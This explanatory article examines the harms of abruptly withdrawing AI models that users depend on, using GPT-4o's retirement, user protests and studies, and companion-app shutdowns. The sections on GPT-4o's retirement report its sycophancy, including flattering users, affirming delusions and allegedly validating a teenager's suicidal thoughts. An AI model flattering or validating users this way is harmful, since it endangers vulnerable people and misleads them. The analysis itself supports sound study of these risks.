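# Harms of abruptly withdrawing an AI model that people already depend on

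## What it means to withdraw an AI model, and who depends on it

Withdrawing an AI model means ending its users' access to it. The decision usually lies with the provider, the company that runs the model and controls access to it, though a government can also force a withdrawal. Most withdrawals are routine. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes the company's retirements of its Claude models to the cost and complexity of keeping old models open to the public. Many users move to the newer model with little trouble. Others lose something they cannot easily replace. A company's product may stop working, a person may lose a companion they talked to every day, or a clinic may lose a check on its own mistakes. Withdrawal can also do good, because some models cause harm while they run and keeping them available prolongs that harm.

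Withdrawing a model could affect a very large number of people. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chat product, had about 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, up from more than 900 million in February (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). In July, CTV News reported that OpenAI's models reach more than two million businesses, by the company's own count.

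*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported in December that about a quarter of US businesses use AI, citing Census Bureau figures. The share has climbed quickly. It was between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Older figures do not compare well with these because the Bureau widened its survey question in November 2025 from AI use in "producing goods or services" to AI use in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Firms that use AI also tend to be large. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

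All of these numbers measure use, which is very different from dependence. A florist who uses a chatbot to help write her newsletter counts as one business, and so does a software company whose whole product is built on someone else's model.

### Hosted models and downloadable weights

Most people use a model through a chat product such as ChatGPT. Companies can also connect their own software to a model through an API, which lets their programs send requests to the provider. OpenAI counts companies as business customers if they pay for a workplace version of ChatGPT or use its models through its developer platform. People who use software connected to a model may depend on the model without knowing it. For example, someone who types a question into an online shop's help window may be talking to a model from a provider they have never heard of.

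On both routes, the model runs on servers that the provider owns or rents. The user's phone or office computer holds only an app or a few lines of code that send and receive text. Each API request names a model. When the provider stops accepting requests for that model, every program that uses it fails at the same moment, whether or not the program's owner read the notice.

Installed software is lost less abruptly. A company that bought a word processor fifteen years ago has a copy on its own disk, and that copy usually still runs after the maker stops selling or updating it. The company can choose when to replace it, but goes without new security fixes until then.

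Users may not all lose a model at the same moment, because several hosts may offer it. The dates in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, its public schedule of shutdowns, cover only the platforms that Anthropic operates. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, runs some of the same models on a service called Bedrock and sets its own end dates there. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* promises that a model will stay on Bedrock for at least twelve months after its launch there. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the equivalent schedule for its API, mentions that some developers may be able to keep a model past its shutdown date by arranging dedicated capacity. That option is open to customers with a sales contact but not to people with a monthly subscription.

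The exception is a model whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers needed to run it. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own machines for as long as they like, and the developer cannot shut those copies down. CTV News reported that many businesses were turning to cheaper models, including open-source ones, particularly from China. Their motive was cost, but the open-source models also give them some protection against withdrawal.

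How well an open model protects its users from withdrawal depends on how they run it. The largest open models need expensive hardware, so many firms rent access from a hosting company, which can drop a model like any other provider. The customer can then take the same weights to a different host, which a user of a closed model cannot do. This permanence is a drawback if a published model turns out to be dangerous, because nobody can recall it.

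### Kinds of withdrawal

Providers use different terms for withdrawing a model. OpenAI uses "deprecation" for the whole process of retiring a model, and "sunset" and "shut down" for the end of that process. Anthropic classes its models as active, legacy, deprecated or retired. Terms like these cover five different events, which affect users differently.

- Deprecation is the announcement that a model will shut down on a later date, while it still works. On June 11, 2026, OpenAI told developers that the first GPT-5 snapshot (a fixed, dated version of a model) would shut down on December 11.
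- Retirement is a planned and permanent withdrawal, after which requests to the model fail. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5, 2026, two months after announcing it.
- Suspension is a withdrawal that is or may be temporary, usually on an authority's order or for safety reasons. A US government ban cut off Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, an episode that NL Times' *AI model retirement, trade bans expose fragility of centralized artificial intelligence* (2026) mentions.
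- Silent replacement happens when a provider puts a different model behind the same name without telling users. In OpenAI's API, for instance, the name "gpt-4-turbo-preview" was only a pointer to a dated snapshot. A provider that moves such a pointer overnight changes every program that uses the name.
- Removal of a feature leaves the model running and takes away part of what users could do with it. The version of Anthropic's API dated October 21, 2026 rejects any request that sets the "temperature", a number that controls how random the model's answers are.

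Removing a feature is not strictly a withdrawal, since the model is still available, but that distinction may matter little to a customer whose product relied on the feature.

A suspension and a retirement look the same to the user at first, but they call for different responses. After a retirement, the user has to migrate, which means moving software or habits to another model. During a suspension, nobody outside the negotiations knows whether access will return in a day or never, so a company has to decide whether to pay for a migration that may turn out to be unnecessary.

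Silent replacement is the hardest of the five to study because no requests fail and no schedule gives a date for the change. Users may notice only that answers have become shorter or colder, or that a prompt that worked last week no longer does, and they can't easily tell whether the model has changed or its answers are just varying as usual.

Even a retirement is less final for the provider than for the user. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term and hopes to make past models public again someday. But users can't use a preserved model until the provider decides to run it.

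### Practical, emotional and safety-critical dependence

Practical dependence is the most common kind. It builds up in habits, in prompts that a user has adjusted over months, and in code written for answers in a certain form. Users lose working time from the first day, because programs that call the old model return errors until somebody changes them. Prompts also need retesting, since a new model can respond differently to the same instruction. If a decent substitute exists, the loss is mostly limited to the one-time work of migrating. Otherwise, users lose the ability itself and whatever they had built on it.

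Fine-tuned models fall between those two outcomes. A customer makes one by training a provider's base model further on the customer's own examples. OpenAI runs such a model only until it deprecates the base model. The customer still has the examples and could in principle train again on a newer base model, but OpenAI is also closing its self-serve fine-tuning, and from January 6, 2027, even active customers will be unable to start new training jobs.

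Researchers are an unusual case of practical dependence because a better model can't replace the one they studied. Repeating a 2024 experiment, for example, requires the same 2024 model. Anthropic lists researchers' loss of models they need for ongoing and comparative studies among the downsides of retirement.

People can also depend on a model emotionally, when they treat it as an AI companion (a friend, partner or confidant), whether or not the provider sold it as one. Many people felt this way about GPT-4o, which OpenAI built for general use. On the first day without the model, they lose its manner of talking and the sense that they are speaking to the same someone as yesterday. A replacement can feel like a stranger even if it scores higher on every test. In a help page for users who miss an older Claude model, Anthropic suggests ways to adapt to the new one but concedes that they "can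 only go so far". It also suggests that users keep the life cycle in mind when relating to a model, since the company has deprecated most of its models around a year after release.

The person suffers a second loss, going without any company or support, only if they find nothing and nobody else to turn to. That may never happen to somebody with friends and a therapist, but for somebody who had only the model, it may begin the evening the model is withdrawn.

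Dependence on a model is safety-critical when the model catches mistakes or threats before they cause harm, for example by checking prescriptions or looking for signs of an intruder on a network. Withdrawing the model removes this protection immediately, but the loss is easy to miss because nothing may go wrong on the first day. The risk of harm stays higher until a fallback takes over, which may be another model, another system or a person following a manual procedure. Without a fallback, errors that the model would have caught start to get through, and the damage grows over time.

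The harm from withdrawing a model also depends heavily on how the surrounding software handles errors. In October 2025, OpenAI removed text-moderation, an older model that developers could use to screen text for harmful content, after giving six months' notice and naming a successor. Suppose a forum's owner missed the notice. If the forum's code publishes posts when the check fails ("fail open"), harmful posts go up unscreened. If the code blocks them ("fail closed"), no new posts appear. Most owners would notice within an hour that posts had stopped, but might not notice for weeks that posts were going unscreened.

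One person can depend on a model in all three ways. A freelance writer may draft with it, confide in it, and ask it whether two medicines are safe to take together.

### Four quantities for comparing cases

Withdrawals of chatbots, drugs and medical devices can be compared by how much notice users had, how similar the closest substitute was, how deeply users depended on what they lost, and how much harm the withdrawal prevented.

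The notice period runs from the announcement to the moment access ends. It can be zero in an emergency. For ordinary retirements, the large providers promise between two weeks and six months, depending on the company and the type of model. Users may get less notice than this, because providers email the developers who pay them, and those developers' customers find out only if somebody passes the message on.

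How close a substitute is depends as much on the use as on the model. OpenAI names a replacement for most of the models it shuts down, and a firm that uses a model to sort invoices will often find that the replacement works as well or better. Someone attached to the old model's character may not consider it a replacement at all. Sometimes the provider doesn't name one. When OpenAI announced the end of its video model Sora 2 in the API, it left the column for a recommended replacement blank, and developers had to look to other companies.

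Depth of dependence is how much of a person's life, a firm's income or a clinic's safety relies on the model. The number of users is a poor measure of it. Whether they pay is a slightly better one, and by Faisal's figures roughly one in twelve of ChatGPT's weekly users pays. But a lonely teenager on the free tier may depend on ChatGPT far more than an office worker whose employer bought the subscription.

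The last quantity, the harm prevented, has to be weighed against the first. Anthropic says that it retires models to make room for new ones. In that case, another month of access costs the provider money and ties up computing capacity but puts hardly anyone in danger, so the argument for long notice is strong. If the model is helping people hurt themselves or others, another month of access allows more injuries. Roughly, an extra day of notice is worth giving as long as it spares users more harm than the model does in that day. This is hard to estimate because users' losses are often visible at once, while whoever orders an emergency withdrawal may have to guess at a harm that has not happened yet.

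### How a natural experiment measures a loss

Complaints show that a withdrawal hurt some people, but not how much, or how many others hardly noticed. Better estimates come from natural experiments, in which an outside event changes access for some people and not for others. The usual method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the group that kept access from the change over the same period in the group that lost it.

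Suppose, with invented numbers, that one country blocks a chatbot and its neighbour does not. Programmers in the first country finish 50 tasks a week before the block and 43 after it. Programmers in the second go from 48 to 46, perhaps because of a holiday that week. The estimated effect of the block is (43 − 50) − (46 − 48) = −5 tasks a week, a tenth of what the first group used to finish. Comparing only the first country before and after the block would have given −7, because it would have included the drop of 2 tasks that happened even without a block.

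The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the block. Researchers can check this only indirectly, for example by seeing whether the groups changed together in the months before it. The estimate is also too small if some people in the blocked country get around the block, because it then averages people who lost the tool with people who kept it. The result depends on when researchers measure it, since they would see the initial disruption in the first few days but only the loss that remains after people have found substitutes in later months.

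When a provider retires a hosted model everywhere on the same day, researchers have no unaffected group for comparison. They can still compare heavy users with light users, but the two groups differ in many other ways, so the result is weaker. A block limited to one country gives them a much better comparison.

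## GPT-4o in ChatGPT, 2025 to 2026

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice in August 2025, then partly reversed the decision within days. It withdrew the model again in February 2026, this time with fifteen days' notice, and did not reverse the decision. Thousands of people protested, many because they felt they were losing a friend. Meanwhile, families were suing OpenAI over deaths they blamed on the same model.

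### The two withdrawals

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to Wu (2026) in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*. That ended on August 7, 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o for most users. During the launch demonstration, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy.

Complaints filled the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit almost immediately, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Some people had lost a workflow, and others missed the model's personality. Three days after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4o would come back. He also wrote that suddenly withdrawing models that people depended on in their workflows "was a mistake". Paying subscribers got GPT-4o back after a brief suspension, but free users lost it permanently in August, without notice.

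Even subscribers who regained GPT-4o could not always use it. On September 2, OpenAI announced that it would route some sensitive conversations to a different model, regardless of which model the user had selected. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on September 27 that the switch could happen in the middle of a chat. Subscribers who kept GPT-4o mainly as a confidant could therefore lose access to it during the sensitive conversations they wanted it for.

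Questions about GPT-4o overwhelmed a livestreamed session with Altman in late October 2025. According to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in To Vima, Altman answered that the model was harming some users, but that paying adults would keep access to it, at least for now. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13.

In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) said it was retiring the model mainly because hardly anyone still chose it and its successors now offered much of what people had liked about it. After the August protest, the company had worked on the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and on their help with creative ideas, and had added settings for warmth and enthusiasm. It also said that retiring old models would let it concentrate on the ones most people use.

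According to OpenAI's help page, businesses and schools could keep using GPT-4o until April 3 inside Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that customers configure themselves. OpenAI also left GPT-4o in its API at first, but on February 17 it removed "chatgpt-4o-latest", the API name for the version that ChatGPT had used. By Wu's account, the newest fixed snapshot as of August 2026 dated from November 2024. Even users who could connect to the API therefore could not get back the GPT-4o they had been talking to in January.

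### How many people 0.1% was

OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day, but it did not give a headcount. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users that February, and 0.1% of them would be about 900,000 people. The percentage may refer to daily users instead, and if half of the weekly users opened ChatGPT on a typical day, the figure would be around 450,000. The Wall Street Journal estimated that the number could be in the hundreds of thousands.

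The 0.1% figure also understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could choose it, because free users had no access. If about one user in twelve paid, as in December 2026, then 0.1% of all users was about 1.2% of paying users. Those subscribers had to pick GPT-4o from a submenu at the start of every new chat, so few were using it by accident. A daily count also leaves out anyone who talked to the model only once or twice a week.

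In early 2026, OpenAI was withdrawing GPT-4o from several hundred thousand people who had gone out of their way to keep it. They were a small minority. Even if 1.2% of subscribers were using it, nearly all were using something else.

### What the protesters said

Users protested on X under the hashtag #keep4o. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, collected the public English-language posts with that tag from August 6 to 14, 2025, a total of 1,482 posts from 381 accounts. Two researchers read every post and checked it for ten signs of dependence. Most posts (59%) showed none. About 27% expressed emotional attachment, 13% described practical reliance on the model, and 6% did both. One person who ran a creative business called the loss "a huge blow". Another said their companion, Rui, was "not Rui" on any other model.

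Lai argues that the removal of choice turned private losses into a campaign about rights, and that attachment and reliance alone do not explain why people organized. Subscribers could pick a model from a menu until August 7, when OpenAI removed the menu and chose for them. To test her argument, Lai used lists of phrases to score how strongly each post complained of lost choice and to detect whether it made claims about users' rights. Rights claims appeared in 28% of the posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 15% of the others. Expressions of grief and betrayal were not significantly more common in the posts about choice.

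This is weak evidence for a strong claim, because the difference depends heavily on 31 posts. Those posts used words such as "forced" or "imposed", and 16 of them also made claims about rights. Another 41 posts said explicitly, but less harshly, that OpenAI had removed a choice. Of these, 15% made claims about rights, no higher than the rate among posts that mentioned choice barely or not at all. People angry enough to write "forced" may also be more likely to talk about rights, whatever made them angry. Lai calls the pattern suggestive and does not claim to have shown a cause.

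Wu's study is much larger and follows the movement through the final retirement. It covers 61,846 original posts in 38 languages, made by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Wu defined the categories and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, to sort the posts. About 57,400 posts were clear enough to classify, and 22,879 of those gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o or for objecting to OpenAI's actions. A post could count towards two reasons, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

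| Reason given | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support and continuity of the relationship | 36.7% |
| The model's style and the quality of its answers | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and the legitimacy of the decision | 29.3% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Public value and social ethics | 25.2% |
| Personalized help and a shared history of work | 11.4% |
| Other | 1.6% |

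No single reason dominates. Emotional ties are the most common, but they appear in only about 15% of the posts Wu could classify, since most posts gave no reason.

Wu also sorted the demands that people made, and the results fit Lai's argument better than her own test does. In 46% of the posts with a demand, people wanted OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, slightly more than the 42% in which they asked for access to GPT-4o. In one in five, they wanted users to have more control over which model they use, and in 1% they asked for compensation. So a large part of the movement was objecting to how OpenAI made the decision, though people might still have protested if it had consulted them.

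Only 2.3% of the classifiable posts were mainly about alternatives, such as another company's model. Lai explains a similar gap in her sample using the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between leaving a failing organization ("exit") and complaining to it ("voice"). Someone who believes that their companion exists only in OpenAI's model has nowhere else to take it, so complaining is the only option.

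Wu's percentages are provisional. So far, one person has independently checked the reasons in a sample of 200 posts, and agreement with the majority verdict of five AI models was moderate to good, depending on the category. Nobody has yet checked the demands this way, so small differences between categories of demand, such as 46% against 42%, may not mean much.

### What a hashtag cannot measure

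Both samples consist of people who chose to post under a slogan for keeping the model. People who switched to GPT-5 and preferred it had no reason to use the slogan, and neither did people who were too upset or embarrassed to mention an AI companion in public. Wu's 6,270 accounts amount to roughly 1% of the people who were choosing GPT-4o each day in January, and nothing suggests that they were representative. Lai's 27% therefore shouldn't be read as the share of GPT-4o users who were emotionally attached to it.

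A few accounts also wrote a large share of the posts. In Lai's sample, the ten most active accounts wrote 28% of the posts, and one person wrote 79. The accounts in Wu's study averaged almost ten posts each.

We can learn even less about clinical harm from the posts. Neither study measured anyone's depression, sleep or risk of suicide before or after either withdrawal. Someone who writes on X that they are grieving may be describing a bad week or the start of a serious illness, and is also writing for an audience. Personal accounts outside X have the same limits. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of a suicide attempt in April 2025, and he called its retirement "evil". Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, warned that losing the model could lead to suicides. Both may be right, and their testimony is a good reason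 to look for such harm, but we cannot tell from it how common the harm was.

In August 2025, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for subscribers but not for free users, which created something close to a natural experiment. A researcher with health data on both groups could have compared them, but only roughly. People who pay for ChatGPT probably differ from people who don't, and the subscribers who missed GPT-4o most had the strongest reason to keep paying.

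### The case for retiring it

GPT-4o's best-known fault was sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Its training probably contributed. Former participants told the Wall Street Journal that researchers had shown ChatGPT users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates to the model on the ones users preferred. People tend to like answers that agree with them. An April 2025 update made the model so sycophantic that users started baiting it for fun. When one asked whether they were among the smartest, kindest and most moral people who had ever lived, ChatGPT replied that they might be closer to that than they realized. OpenAI went back to the March version, but To Vima reported that the model remained sycophantic.

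GPT-4o's tendency to affirm whatever users told it explains much of the affection for it. That tendency can comfort a person who is lonely or ashamed, but it may also confirm a person's belief that strangers are spying on them. The Human Line Project, a support group for victims, had collected about 300 cases of delusions related to chatbots by February 2026, and said that most involved GPT-4o. Its founder called the model's retirement overdue.

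The law firm Edelson filed the first wrongful-death suit against OpenAI in August 2025 for the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April (Edelson, 2026). His parents allege that GPT-4o fostered a psychological dependence in him, validated his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. Seven more suits followed in California by mid-November. Relatives of people who had died filed four of them, and living users filed the other three.

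On February 3, 2026, ten days before GPT-4o's retirement, a San Francisco Superior Court judge grouped twelve cases for joint handling (*Order Re*). The plaintiffs allege in their petition that defects in the design built dependency, including a memory full of intimate details, humanlike shows of empathy, heightened sycophancy and constant availability. One of the cases concerns Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself. According to the suit, ChatGPT had convinced him that he was a "warrior with divine purpose". OpenAI has failed to halt a separate suit over the same deaths (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*).

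The group had grown to 33 suits by December 1, 2026, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Judge Ethan Schulman, who now oversees the cases, appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, and MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI says it is a service, which would shield the company from the stricter standards of product liability law. The families say putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety was a design defect. Separately, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026).

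Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*, written by lawyers for some of the plaintiffs, describes the coordinated suits as arising from GPT-4o, but that is no longer true of all of them. The Lebanese family's son, who was 15, first wrote to ChatGPT about suicide in late March 2026 and died in April. By then, GPT-4o was no longer available in ordinary ChatGPT accounts. If the family's account is right, retiring GPT-4o did not remove the danger from ChatGPT.

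In August 2025, OpenAI listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. The January announcement gives no safety reason for retiring GPT-4o, but people briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that safety was a reason. In internal meetings, OpenAI officials said they found GPT-4o's potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move users to safer models.

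If that was an important reason, it seems odd that OpenAI left GPT-4o in the API and let business customers keep it in Custom GPTs for seven more weeks. The company may have thought the danger lay mainly in long personal conversations on consumer accounts, and the September routing is consistent with that. But developers can also build companions through the API.

The lawsuits and the Human Line cases, like the hashtag samples, were not randomly selected. GPT-4o was the default model for more than a year in a product with hundreds of millions of users, so it would appear in most such cases from that period even if it were no more dangerous than any other model. Showing that retiring it would prevent harm requires comparing it with the models that replaced it.

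### Were the newer models colder or safer?

Many protesters said that the newer models had lost GPT-4o's empathy. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this by putting the same scripted messages to GPT-4o and two later OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-5-mini. A clinical psychologist wrote fourteen scenarios, eight about mental health and six about companionship. They included a person with suicidal thoughts, a grieving relative, a user who wants a romance with the AI, and a lonely retiree who is coming to depend on it. Each conversation had ten user messages, and each model went through each scenario five times. That produced 2,100 replies, which an AI judge scored from 1 to 10 on six scales. The three most relevant scales gave these averages:

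| Scale | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Detecting a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be chance, but the differences on the other two measures were not. GPT-5-mini was better than GPT-4o at noticing that someone was in danger, and worse at holding back advice that it should have left to a professional. In the scenario about panic attacks, it scored two points lower than GPT-4o on safe advice.

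Averages over a whole conversation hide the most worrying result. In a scenario where a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm is in acute distress, GPT-4o's score for crisis detection fell to 3.6 at the second and third messages, and in two of the five runs it missed the crisis entirely in those turns. GPT-5-mini's average never fell below 7.8. In the scenario with the lonely retiree, GPT-4o's score fell from 10 at the start to 4 by the eighth message, while GPT-5-mini's stayed close to 10.

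Keeman and Keeman suggest that people missed GPT-4o because its replies varied more than GPT-5-mini's. That variation may have produced more moments of striking warmth, and people remember high points better than averages. This explanation is a guess, and their own data weaken it, since o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more and nobody campaigned to save it. They answer that o4-mini was mainly a developer tool, so few people talked to it.

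The empathy result is weaker evidence than the title implies. All three models had a median score of 9 out of 10, which left little room for differences. The judge was a product of the first author's company, and no clinicians scored the replies as a check. Scripted messages can't reproduce months of shared history. In Wu's data, many people missed a style of talking or a relationship, which an empathy score may not capture. The test also left out GPT-5.2, the model that most of GPT-4o's last users would have moved to.

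The crisis results are more convincing because the gaps were larger, though they come from the same judge and only a few runs per scenario. They are the best argument for retiring GPT-4o that does not depend on lawsuits. They also show that a person who moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5-mini was more likely to get a response to a cry for help, but also more likely to get advice on problems such as panic attacks that should have come from a doctor.

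### What two weeks' notice changed

Users still protested in 2026, despite the notice. In Wu's data, posting climbed quickly after the January announcement, peaked around February 13 at a higher level than in August 2025, and stayed high for some time. More than 20,000 people signed petitions, one of which demanded "the retirement of Sam Altman, not GPT‑4o". Many users saw the retirement date, the day before Valentine's Day, as a cruel joke on people in romantic relationships with the model.

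The notice may still have helped, because counting posts is a poor way to measure distress. By 2026 the movement had six months of practice, a deadline to organize around, and evidence from the August reversal that protest could work. The users affected in 2026 were also likely to take the loss harder. In August 2025, OpenAI took GPT-4o from almost everyone, including people who hardly noticed, but by February 2026 most of the remaining users were subscribers who had deliberately kept using it.

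Two weeks' notice was better than none for people who depended on GPT-4o for practical work. Somebody who wrote with it could finish a project, save useful conversations and try the same prompts on GPT-5.2 while the old model was still available. During those weeks OpenAI published a help document for people upset by the change, and its *Model Release Notes* record a February 10 update to the style of GPT-5.2's everyday version. Two weeks is still short for a business that has built its routines around one model. After the first withdrawal, Platformer had argued that users deserve at least several months' notice, except where a model risks catastrophic harm.

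For people who treated GPT-4o as a companion, the main benefit of notice was probably the chance to say goodbye, which one user in Lai's sample had wished for in August. But most of the movement wanted something that notice could not provide. Of the posts in Wu's data that made a demand, only 12% asked for fair transition arrangements, such as longer notice or a better substitute.

The six months of restored access may have helped users more than the final two weeks. OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back partly because subscribers said they needed more time to move their work, and by January nearly all of them had moved. Those months served as a long transition period, although OpenAI didn't call them one. But OpenAI set no end date until January 29, and in October Altman had promised that access would continue for the time being. The users most attached to GPT-4o could reasonably take that as a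 reason not to prepare.

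## AI companions that were shut down or restricted

Replika, Soulmate, the Moxie robot and Character.AI offered company or characters to talk to from the start, unlike GPT-4o, so their makers had more reason to expect that a sudden change would hurt users. The notice users got ranged from none to about a month. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 such episodes, including these, from between February 2023 and May 2026. Half happened for safety or regulatory reasons.

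### Replika, February 2023

Replika is a companion app made by Luka. Subscribers could make their Replika a romantic partner and engage in erotic role-play with it. On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content through the app. Luka tightened its age checks and removed erotic role-play without warning.

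The order applied to Italy and was about children, but Luka removed the feature for adults everywhere. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that companions that used to flirt back now answered "let's change the subject". Reddit moderators posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. On March 24, seven weeks after the order, Luka let anyone who had joined before February 1 go back to the earlier version.

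After Replika removed erotic role-play, many users felt they had lost the companion itself, although everyone could still open the app and talk. Even free users, who had never had erotic role-play, complained that their Replika's personality had changed.

De Freitas and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Users posted four times as often after the change, so raw counts of unhappy posts exaggerate the shift. But the share of each day's posts that were negative also rose, by 11 percentage points, whereas it fell by one point over the same weeks of 2022. Posts containing phrases linked to mental-health trouble, such as "I want to die", remained rare but increased from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% of posts to 0.65%. After the change, posts mentioning a refund were five times as common as these.

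The forum data stop at the end of February, before Luka restored the feature, so they can't show whether restoring it helped. De Freitas and colleagues tested this with a hypothetical case, asking 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update that left their companion cold and uninterested. On a 100-point scale of mourning, people averaged 51 if they had no way back and 39 if the company let them return to the old version. People who imagined an update that changed nothing averaged 8. The option to return therefore removed only a little over a quarter of the extra mourning in this imagined case.

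In another experiment, an update that improved the companion's language skills raised mourning slightly, from 14 to 21. An update that let the companion love hundreds of other users at once raised it to 40. A company can therefore upset users with a change its engineers consider an improvement.

### Soulmate, 2023

Soulmate, another companion app, closed altogether later that year. Its users had about a week's notice, and Do and colleagues found no practical help for them, such as a tool for exporting conversations.

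Jaime Banks, a professor at Syracuse University, heard about the closure in time to study it as it happened. She told Scientific American that she got ethics approval within about 24 hours, and she asked for volunteers on a users' forum. Banks (2024), in *Deletion, departure, death*, analysed written answers from 58 users in the days around the shutdown. Most described a complicated loss that they compared to a death or considered an actual death. According to the Syracuse University iSchool, a few people were only disappointed, while others were deeply distraught.

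The people Banks heard from knew they had been talking to software. Many had subscribed after a loss or a period of isolation, and some said they were autistic or introverted. As she summarized their view, the companion might not be real, but their feelings about the connection were.

Most of the 58 users in Banks's study coped by saving their companion's persona to recreate it on another platform, and many worked out what to do together with the companion. Even a week's warning gave them time to save something, which users of an app that vanished overnight would not have had. It is harder to tell whether the warning made them feel better, because Banks had no comparison group of people who got no warning, and all her participants had volunteered through a forum.

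### Moxie, late 2024

Moxie was a robot about a foot tall, with large green eyes and the voice of a boy of about eight. Its maker, Embodied, designed it to teach social and emotional skills to children aged five to ten, including neurodivergent children. It reached tens of thousands of American families, according to *I Don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025). Parents bought the robot, but its conversation came from a language model in a data centre. Each question a child asked cost the company money to answer, according to Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye*. When a funding round collapsed in late 2024, Embodied could not keep the service running.

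Embodied announced the shutdown in advance and wrote a letter meant to help parents explain it to their children. It then released OpenMoxie, a project intended to keep the robot's basic functions working without the company's cloud service. Embodied offered Moxie's owners more help than users of Soulmate or Replika were initially offered.

Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026), in *Rip Moxie*, studied Embodied's public messages and users' reactions online. They concluded that the company had missed chances to prepare families for the robot's last conversations and had left the emotional and technical work to parents. Yang and colleagues call OpenMoxie "damage control" because it came late, lacked support and required technical skill. Parents without that skill could not use it and still had to explain to their children why the robot had stopped talking.

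Yang and colleagues also showed 72 American adults a four-minute video of children upset by the shutdown and asked who was responsible. Participants blamed the company most often, but also named parents, developers, marketers and the government. They split almost evenly on whether the service should have to continue after a company closes. Opponents mentioned business realities and the risk of unhealthy dependence. The most common technical suggestion was to make a robot's basic functions work offline from the start, which would have made the robot depend much less on the company's survival.

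This evidence doesn't show how many children were distressed, or for how long. Yang and colleagues found only 11 videos directly about the shutdown and picked four that showed distress. Neither team assessed the children directly.

### Character.AI, 2025 to 2026

Character.AI, a service where people talk to chatbots that play characters, had about 20 million monthly users in 2025. A 14-year-old user had died by suicide after months of intensive conversations with one of its chatbots. The resulting lawsuit alleges that the design encouraged emotional dependence without adequate safeguards. In October 2025, under legal and regulatory pressure, the company announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by late November. It phased out their access, first limiting them to two hours a day.

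Of the four withdrawals, this ban had the strongest case for acting quickly. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) describes it as "much-needed" but reports that several users called it "absolute hell". Both judgments can be true, because a teenager who spends every evening with a chatbot may be at more risk than most from either keeping it or losing it.

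Adult users also faced uncertainty a year later, when Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. In early December, the company reported in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* that a bidder had offered more than $32 million for the platform. If the court approves the sale, the service will keep running and adults' data will go to the new owner.

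A companion can survive its maker's bankruptcy if somebody buys the business, whereas Soulmate's closure ended its companions. But the buyer also needs the chats, because without them the character would have no record of the user. Those chats can be extremely private, and forty-two attorneys general objected to Character.AI selling them, as TechSpot reported in *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. The obvious solution is to ask each user whether they prefer privacy or continuity.

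The sale excludes minors' accounts and data. A 16-year-old who lost open-ended chat in 2025 and hoped to resume at 18 will probably find the old conversations gone. Adults may not keep the same companion either, since a new owner can change the characters as Luka changed Replika.

### Comparing 30 disruptions

Each of these episodes differs from the others in so many ways that comparing any two of them can't isolate the effect of notice or support. Do and colleagues tried to separate these effects by rating all 30 events as high or low on four risk factors:

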